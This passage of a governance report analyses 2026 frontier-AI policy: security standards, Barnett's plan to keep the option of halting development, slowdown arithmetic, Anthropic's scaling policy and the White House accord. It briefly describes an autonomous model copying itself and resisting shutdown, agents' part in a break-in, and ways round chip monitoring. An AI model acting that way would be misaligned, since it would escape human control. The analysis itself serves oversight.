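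Current laws set only general security requirements. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and California requires large developers to describe their security practices, but neither specifies a RAND level. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs US defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service.

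The new federal reviews create their own security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models and their vulnerabilities in government systems could make those systems a target. A foreign government that cannot break into a developer's network might try an agency with weaker protection, so the reviewers need security at least as good as the developer's.

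Better security can keep an attacker from suddenly obtaining the most advanced model before defenders know it exists, though rivals can still reach the capability by other routes.

### Do early rules entrench the leaders?

When only a few companies understand a technology, officials who regulate it early have to rely on those companies' advice. Critics fear that the companies will then shape the rules to suit themselves. After the June order, for example, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft its standard for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Even an excellent standard could depend on methods that only rich companies can afford.

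Fixed costs are the simplest way this could happen. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 1 per cent of it, while a company with $10 million pays half of its revenue. California and New York respond by limiting their heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts most start-ups. The EU's threshold has no revenue condition, so a small company that trained a very large model would face the full duties, although few small companies could afford to.

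Selective access could do more than paperwork to entrench the leaders. When the government and a developer choose trusted partners together, the chosen companies get a better tool than their competitors. De Mooy notes that nobody has published how they chose the partners in June. A small software company outside the group had no rule it could satisfy to gain access and nobody to appeal to. These are strong reasons to keep periods of selective access short and to publish the criteria, but they are not arguments against a reporting duty or a security standard for the largest developers.

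Waiting also affects who holds power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the leaders will resist limits more strongly as their power becomes clearer, so early rules may be the only ones that can restrain them. They suggest, for instance, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This argument is convincing only for rules meant to restrain the leaders. If a licensing system is expensive to enter, introducing it early would not make it fairer.

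Leicht worries more about power moving from companies to the state. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models the review covers, and the government gets access before anyone else. He argues that officials could delay a release even without the power to ban a model, by testing more slowly or returning calls late. If the evidence is classified, a company or a member of Congress would find it hard to show that a delay was unjustified.

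He thinks opposing all security measures is hopeless, because the risks are real and politicians will respond to them. He would divide the power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, so that intelligence agencies are not the only experts. He also wants independent organisations to test models, which would give the public and smaller agencies a source of knowledge outside the companies and the government. Finally, he supports an accident investigator who could demand evidence but not regulate, like the US body that investigates plane crashes.

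None of these protections is complete. Outside testers depend on developers for access and often on a few funders. CAISI belongs to the department that sent the June letter, and a president can change its priorities. A statute would be harder to change, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote in July that a major AI law looked unlikely in 2026.

Leicht would accept a less polished law if Congress could pass it soon, because he expects more power to move to the executive while Congress waits. He also warns that legislators acting during a crisis tend to give the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks.

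## Keeping the ability to slow or stop development

The laws in force in 2026 let governments question a developer, fine it or, in the European Union, order a model off the market. None would let governments halt frontier training worldwide. Barnett asks what governments would need to keep that option open.

### The agreement Barnett has in mind

Barnett tests whether governments could still slow or stop development by asking whether they could carry out one plan, based on a proposed international agreement. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, use hardware mechanisms to detect forbidden training, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres. They would also restrict research that could undermine the ban, such as work on general-purpose capabilities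 or on training one model across many sites. Each state would let others verify its compliance, because a state is unlikely to hold back for long if it suspects a rival is continuing.

People could keep using existing models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. The plan therefore targets the frontier, in Toner's sense, and would leave hackers with the models they already have. The same monitoring would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety techniques in large training runs. It would be less useful to a government that relied on liability lawsuits or company reports.

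### Why running a model is harder to restrain

The plan concentrates on training because a finished model runs on so few chips. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters, either to detect forbidden uses, such as designing weapons, or to confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

Deleting the weights would not solve this, and nobody can yet verify deletion. Even with tamper-proof records of the training run, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer could do this more easily than an outside spy. A model that could do AI research could also discover better training methods just by running, so a ban on large training runs would no longer stop progress.

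### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that could make the plan unworkable and uses his own judgement to rate how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
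| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can act autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The number of untracked AI chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and 99 per cent were in monitored data centres, the other 100,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model. Smugglers, small buyers and armies with secret data centres could all hide chips, and the prospect of a ban could lead states to stockpile them. New production is easier to track because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they could still switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm this, but they would lose all the economic benefit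 of using them.

A compute limit also loses its effect as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and one chip can perform 10²² FLOP in a year. A hidden cluster would need 10,000 chips to train the model in a year. If algorithmic progress cut the required compute tenfold each year, the cluster would need 1,000 chips after one year, 100 after two and 10 after three.

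For this reason, Barnett thinks governments could not restrain progress for more than a few months without restricting some research. So few people can advance the frontier that officials could interview them regularly and might notice if a rival state recruited many of them for a secret programme. This monitoring would no longer work if AI systems did the research. Developers might also evade the limit by linking many small, permitted clusters over the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for traffic between them.

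An autonomous model might be the hardest to contain if it could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but notes that shielded data centres might survive them.

Political obstacles are easier to reverse. Governments that refuse foreign inspectors today might accept them if they came to fear a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But a change of mind might come too late if untracked chips were already widespread or a dangerous model already existed. That difference is Barnett's main reason for acting before governments agree that a halt is necessary.

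### What governments would do now

Barnett recommends measures that stop short of a halt. He wants governments to locate existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept verification. Governments would also support research on chip monitoring, which has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Developers would report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks, perhaps to inspectors stationed inside the companies. The United States and China would start exchanging information about their data centres and models, partly to build the trust needed for a later agreement.

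Barnett expects these measures to impose relatively little burden today. That is plausible for reporting duties and research, but less so for his suggestion that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few companies, some of which also develop frontier AI. Barnett himself lists the growing influence of AI companies as one way to lose the option of slowing or stopping development.

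### Acting without a clear signal

Barnett recommends acting early because no clear signal will show when it is too late to slow or stop development. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could start dangerous development by itself.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much early action is worth. A simple test is whether

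p × d × B > C

where p is the chance that governments will one day need to halt development, d is the amount by which early measures raise their chance of succeeding, B is the benefit of a successful halt and C is the cost of the measures. If p is 5 per cent and d is 10 percentage points, the benefit has to be more than 200 times the cost. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will easily accept that. Someone who expects expensive but limited cyberattacks may not, and could reasonably prefer to spend the money on repairing software. Barnett's case depends on catastrophic risk to this extent, although it doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely.

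Shifts in earlier forecasts also give some reason to doubt that the window is short. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in January 2025 of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A later Anthropic essay moved the date to 2028. But an extra year would help little if governments need longer than that to find the chips.

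Another objection is that the controls would themselves be dangerous. Under Barnett's plan, officials would decide which research to allow and, in extreme cases, might use military force against a state that broke the agreement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised a similar concern about a proposal by Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

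Barnett wants monitoring that isn't overly invasive, but he proposes no court or other body to restrain the officials in charge. His measures differ in how much power they give those officials. A register of large chip stocks gives them much less than a ban on research, so a legislature could authorise the register now and require a separate vote before anyone used it to stop a training run.

### What slowing the leaders does to the window

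Governments or companies might slow the frontier without stopping it. Whether this shortens the window depends on how the followers make progress. Suppose the leaders would normally reach a new capability in 12 months and the followers are seven months behind:

| Leaders' speed | Leaders reach it | Followers who copy reach it | Independent followers reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | month 12 | month 19 | month 19 |
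| Three-quarters | month 16 | month 23 | month 19 |
| Half | month 24 | month 31 | month 19 |

Followers who copy the leaders always arrive seven months after them, so slowing the leaders gives everyone more time but leaves the window the same length. Defenders who forecast the capability at the start then have up to 31 months to prepare before it spreads, instead of 19.

Independent followers reach the capability in month 19 whatever the leaders do. If the leaders slow to three-quarters speed, the window shrinks to three months. If they slow to half speed, the followers get there first. Defenders then still gain seven months before anyone has the capability, but they lose the period in which only the original leaders have it. In either case, a slowdown doesn't delay the spread of capabilities the leaders have already released, since followers can keep copying those.

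Real followers do some of both. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The estimate draws on a finding by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the US laboratories about 13 months ahead, and IFP thinks distillation closes half of that gap. Chinese developers also save money by adopting proven methods and buying training data after its price has fallen.

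These figures are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs stay close through distillation and loopholes in export controls, but the company would benefit commercially from restrictions on both.

ChinaTalk's figures give a rough idea of how far the leaders could slow down before losing their lead. Let D be the number of months by which they delay a capability. Followers can copy it seven months after the leaders reach it, or develop it independently 13.5 months after the leaders' original date. If they take the faster route, the gap in months is

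gap = min(7, 13.5 − D)

The lead stays at seven months until the delay exceeds six and a half months. After that, each extra month of delay shortens the lead by a month, and at a delay of 13.5 months the lead is gone. In practice, followers combine copying with their own research, so the lead would probably start to shrink earlier.

If the leaders stopped all copying, the gap would be 13.5 − D from the start. Their lead would be longer, but every month of slowing would shorten it by a month. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Followers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, then test whether they work. Copying may therefore remain easiest in programming, which is closely related to hacking and AI research.

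The method of slowing also matters, because a modest limit on compute would cause only a short delay. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives the leaders a 13-month lead, each halving of their compute sets them back about 3.25 months. Halving it once would therefore leave them with most of their lead. By the same arithmetic, delaying the frontier by a year through compute limits alone would mean cutting the leaders' compute by more than 90 per cent.

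Developers could instead continue their research but hold finished models back for longer. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese companies to stay about the same or even widen. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would give society time to prepare for misuse, but it would not protect anyone from models inside the laboratory, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

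### The calls of 2026 to pace development

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in that break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

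Like Barnett, they were asking for the ability to slow development if necessary. Their focus on automated development also matches his concern about models that can do AI research. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, a reason closer to Toner's adaptation buffer.

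In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the slowdown should begin. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He also claimed that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

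By the formula above, a one-year delay would reduce a seven-month lead to six weeks, and a two-year delay would put Chinese developers more than ten months ahead. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if the followers slow down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with better protection against theft and distillation. Ending distillation would not be enough to keep the lead through a two-year delay, because independent followers would still catch up after 13.5 months. Chip controls would also have to slow the followers' own research, or China would have to agree to slow down.

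The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that chip controls can solve the problem. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the country behind speeds up while the leader pauses. In the model, the country behind stops speeding up when it sees a greater risk of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls could still slow it down, giving the leader time to persuade it of the risk. But neither government welcomed Amodei's call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

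In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes an agreement between the two countries on a hotline for reporting incidents. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

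Amodei's November essay also proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI can build its own successors. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model may help develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

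Other countries would find it hard to check such a limit. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles covered by SALT, the American-Soviet arms agreements that Amodei took as his example, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the company or monitors on the chips might reveal the difference, so Barnett wants governments to develop such monitoring before they need it.

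Until a limit binds several companies, one company's restraint may gain society very little time. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With so small a gap, the delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, but a rival could also reach the next capability about as soon as Anthropic would have without the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

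## Which commitments still bind when many actors catch up

Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to Anthropic. Laws and joint agreements cover more developers, but they can also lose their effect as others reach the same capability. A promise, law or lasting protective measure counts as still binding here if it keeps limiting harm after many actors have caught up, whether or not it has legal force. A valid statute can fail to cover most of the developers that matter, and a repaired software flaw limits harm even though nobody has promised anything.

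Four tests help to predict how well a commitment will last:

1. Does it apply to developers who reach the capability later?
2. Does it aim at the frontier or at a fixed capability?
3. Does it keep its effect if one party breaks it or never joins?
4. Does keeping it remain in each party's interest once rivals have caught up?

There is no right answer to what a rule should target, because one aimed at the frontier can stay workable for longer but does little about a capability that has already spread.

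### How the odds change with the number of actors

Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of releasing a dangerous capability, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of them releases it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, this gives:

| Actors | Chance that none releases it | Risk per actor that would keep this chance at 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 5% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
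| 50 | 8% | 0.4% |

With 14 actors, a release is already more likely than not. If each actor's 5 per cent risk of release is annual, the risk also builds up over time, and the chance that 20 actors all hold back for three years is about 5 per cent.

The least careful developer has a large effect on whether a capability is released. If four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing it and a fifth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that none does is 48 per cent. If the four careful developers were certain never to release it, that chance would rise only to 50 per cent.

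A careful, well-meaning developer can still release something dangerous. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All of them mean well, but the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable view of publication, and in a larger group that person's view is more likely to be badly wrong.

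Suppose the true value of publishing a model is −1, so publication does more harm than good. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would mistakenly publish 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes rises to 58 per cent with five developers and 97 per cent with 20.

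Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in such a situation discuss the decision first, or follow a rule that makes each of them less willing to act alone, such as accepting the majority's view. In the example with 20 developers, each would have to act only on an estimate above about 1.4, instead of zero, to bring the group's risk back to 16 per cent. The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a useful action. The decision then depends on the most pessimistic member, so an agreement that needs every state's consent may fail even when it would benefit them all.

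Both calculations assume that developers decide independently, but real developers influence each other, read the same research and run similar tests, so one flawed test could persuade many of them that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this happening, that each developer then has a 50 per cent chance of publishing, and that otherwise nobody publishes. Each developer's overall risk is still 5 per cent, but the chance that none of 50 publishes is now 90 per cent rather than 8 per cent. If the shared mistake happens, however, about 25 of them publish. Commey's model of how actors acquire substitutes also excludes common shocks.

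One developer's decision can also change the next one's. Once somebody has published a capable model, withholding an equivalent no longer keeps the capability from anyone, so further releases become more likely. A law or a strong professional norm can make all developers less likely to release a model. Nobody has measured the 5 per cent risk for each actor, and the figures for 20 and 50 actors only illustrate how quickly a small individual risk can add up.

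### Company pledges that depend on rivals

The number of developers also affects what one of them achieves by holding back a capability. Its restraint keeps the capability out of circulation only if none of the others releases it. If there are n developers and each of the others independently has a probability p of releasing it, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With p at 5 per cent, that chance is 86 per cent with four developers, 38 per cent with 20 and 8 per cent with 50. The customers and revenue the developer loses by holding back don't fall in the same way. A promise that made sense for one of four leaders may therefore look pointless to one of 50, although a short delay can still help defenders.

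Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, its main justification was a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

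Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards were inadequate for its models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

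The old pledge also let Anthropic withdraw. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments "in a situation where other AI developers aren’t adhering to similar commitments". He admits that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. By this account, the new version made an existing weakness more visible, but it also removed a promise that critics could hold the company to.

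Strict pledges can also discourage companies from disclosing what their models can do. GovAI reports that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Defenders and governments need this information to start preparing. A looser pledge might produce more honest warnings, provided someone outside the company can check them.

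Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company can change it at any time. Some revisions are small, such as Anthropic's clarification in April of two passages whose wording readers had questioned. Others affect what the rules cover, such as the updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, which are listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. New evidence can justify moving a threshold, but a company that sets its own limits can also move one when a model is about to cross it.

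The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

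Under such provisions, one developer's defection can weaken the safeguards of several others. If five companies have a clause like OpenAI's and a sixth releases a dangerous model without protection, all five may relax their rules, even though their own models haven't changed. The clauses are still useful because a company may promise more if it knows it won't have to keep the promise alone, and rivals have a reason to maintain their safeguards if dropping them would lead everyone else to do the same. But that prospect deters only developers that care about the others' safeguards, and a developer that publishes weights for anyone to modify may not.

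Companies sometimes hold back even when no pledge requires it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. The company also decided to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal. Better security keeps some of its value whatever rivals do, because it blocks one way of getting the company's own models.

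People disagree about how far such restraint would go under pressure. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed Anthropic's new scaling policy among his reasons for doubting the company, along with its remark that "you can’t do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarises Amodei's reply, which pointed to the delayed release of Mythos, aggressive filtering of biology requests and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot through these decisions, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The remark about second place suggests that Anthropic would hold back less if it fell behind, which is when a pledge would have to bind.

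The September 2026 promises on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check its safety practices, depend less on what rivals do. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. If another developer refuses, the evaluators can still learn how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behave. Admitting a few outsiders also burdens a company far less than a pause would, so the two companies have less reason to stop admitting them. But the promises don't cover other developers, and either company can end its own arrangement.

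Amodei wants a law to close this gap. His November essay starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", where the risks depend heavily on how each one builds it. Under his proposed rules, as Mathur summarises them, evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. Regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they considered the risks unacceptable. Newcomers in the same country would then have the same duties as the leaders, which no company can bring about through its own promises.

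### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

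Unlike the companies' own policies, the passages of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no exception for when competitors act unsafely. The signatories commit to the controls "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", so one company's defection gives the others no formal excuse. Enforcement is weak because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces embarrassment but no fine. The signatories also acknowledged that governments might eventually "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

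The accord is meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and only six have signed it. None of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models signed. A company that reaches last year's capability in 2027 will not be obliged to join, and neither will the many smaller developers that modify published models.

The signatories will probably find the accord easy to keep because it demands little that conflicts with their interests. A company gains nothing from a model that breaks into other people's systems, and customers and insurers may prefer suppliers with independent audits. The value of those audits is less certain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass, one after a thorough investigation and the other after a brief review. The signatories have promised to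 meet regularly to agree on standards, and if they publish good ones, legislators could later apply them to everyone.

### Why a compute threshold stops covering a capability

A law can reach newcomers who never signed anything, but it needs a way to decide who is covered. Laws on frontier models, such as those of the European Union, California and New York, mainly use the amount of training compute. If a capability first needs 10²⁶ FLOP and better algorithms reduce this by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

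10²⁶ / rᵗ

With r = 3, the requirement after three years is 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below both the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year, and at higher rates a fixed threshold fails sooner:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute needed after three years | Time until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
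|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 10x | 10²³ FLOP | 1 year |
| 60x | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |

Barnett describes how a developer can also stay below a training compute threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer on each task, which adds capability without more training. If the longer reasoning requires a lot of hardware, only the owners of large clusters can do it, and regulators may already be watching those clusters.

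A fixed compute threshold can still work for a law aimed at the most advanced models. Those models will probably keep using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the law will continue to cover them and give officials information about the leading developers. The threshold fails only if legislators want it to track a particular danger, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year as the compute requirement falls, but the law would then cover ever smaller developers. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs $1 billion at first, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply. If hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a threshold that tracks the same capability will cover training runs costing about $13 million after three years and $180,000 after six. By then it could apply to university departments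 and small start-ups, as Toner's argument about fixed capabilities predicts.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous. They suggest that governments would have to expand monitoring drastically or restrict other things, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. These are harder to count than chips and easier to copy, and restricting them would interfere with ordinary research much more than limiting compute would.

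The $500 million revenue condition in California's and New York's AI laws spares small firms, but it may also spare a well-funded laboratory that publishes its model weights for free and so has almost no revenue when it reaches a dangerous capability. A large fine would do little to deter a foreign developer with no office, customers or assets in the state.

The European Commission can fine a foreign company or order it to withdraw a model, which is a serious threat if the company sells access in the EU. If the company has already published the weights, a withdrawal can remove the model from official websites and European hosting services but can't remove the copies people have downloaded.

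Compute thresholds could be supplemented or updated in several ways. The European Commission can already classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify this. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. Capability tests would track a fixed level of capability more directly than compute does, but somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the law applies to it. Officials could start with an inexpensive screening test and examine only the models that do well.

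Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They suggested regulating companies according to features such as their total spending on AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and a company couldn't avoid regulation by training one model just below a limit. It wouldn't cover a small team that reproduces an old capability on a small budget, so this trigger, too, suits rules aimed at frontier developers.

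A national law could also override state laws that cover its gaps. According to Zvi, a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. A national law gives developers a single set of rules, but a mistaken threshold in it would apply nationwide.

### Measures that work without every developer's consent

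Some early measures keep working no matter who builds the next model. Repaired software is the clearest example, and its owners benefit directly. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company needed no agreement with a rival to do so.

The history of the internet supports this approach. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Companies and governments responded by rewarding people who reported flaws, testing software automatically, and improving browsers, operating systems and updates, rather than by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

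Repairs also have limits. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. A repair protects only the people who install it, and a more capable model may find flaws that today's models miss.

Screening orders of synthetic DNA depends on the suppliers rather than on AI developers, since a customer needs the material whichever model gave the advice. If each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of screening properly and an attacker tries five, the chance that all five screen properly is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the attacker will probably find one that doesn't. This is the same calculation as the one about releases, with DNA companies in place of AI developers.

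Screening DNA orders still has an advantage over controls on models. The number of DNA suppliers isn't growing as fast as the number of people who can run a capable model, and a government can license companies that ship physical goods. A supplier may also report a suspicious order to the police, so each attempt carries a risk for the attacker. But a supplier that screens pays for it and may lose customers to one that doesn't. Unless the law requires all suppliers to screen, keeping the commitment isn't clearly in each supplier's interest.

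Chip production is concentrated enough that a few companies and governments can affect almost every developer. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and Barnett points out that only a handful of suppliers provide the lithography machines and special memory these factories need. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a newcomer can't easily avoid the bottleneck.

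As Toner argued about export controls, this bottleneck is more useful for frontier targets than for fixed capabilities. The incentives to preserve it are weak. Chip companies want more customers, and each export restriction gives China another reason to build its own industry. Barnett adds that the absolute number of AI chips in smaller countries is already growing rapidly.

Governments can also train evaluators before they know which developer will matter. People who know how to test a model for hacking skills can apply the same methods to a later model from another company or country, as British and US teams did with Kimi K3. Testers don't need a developer's permission once it has published a model's weights, but for unreleased models they need either its consent or a law requiring access. Barnett suggests placing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission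 does at power plants.

Defenders can learn from evaluations what to expect, which can lengthen the adaptation buffer, though evaluation alone doesn't stop an attack. Governments still have an interest in evaluating models after a capability has spread, because ministers then need to know which models criminals can use. The main danger is neglect, since an evaluation team that loses its staff or budget soon falls behind the technology.

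### Nuclear weapons and encryption

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has lasted longer than many people expected. It recognises five states with nuclear weapons, and almost all others have promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

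The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty targets a fixed capability, which would make it vulnerable if that capability kept getting easier to reach. Unlike in Toner's thought experiment, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not keep shrinking, so the number of states that could build one grew slowly. The treaty doesn't bind states that never joined, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 under a clause that lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

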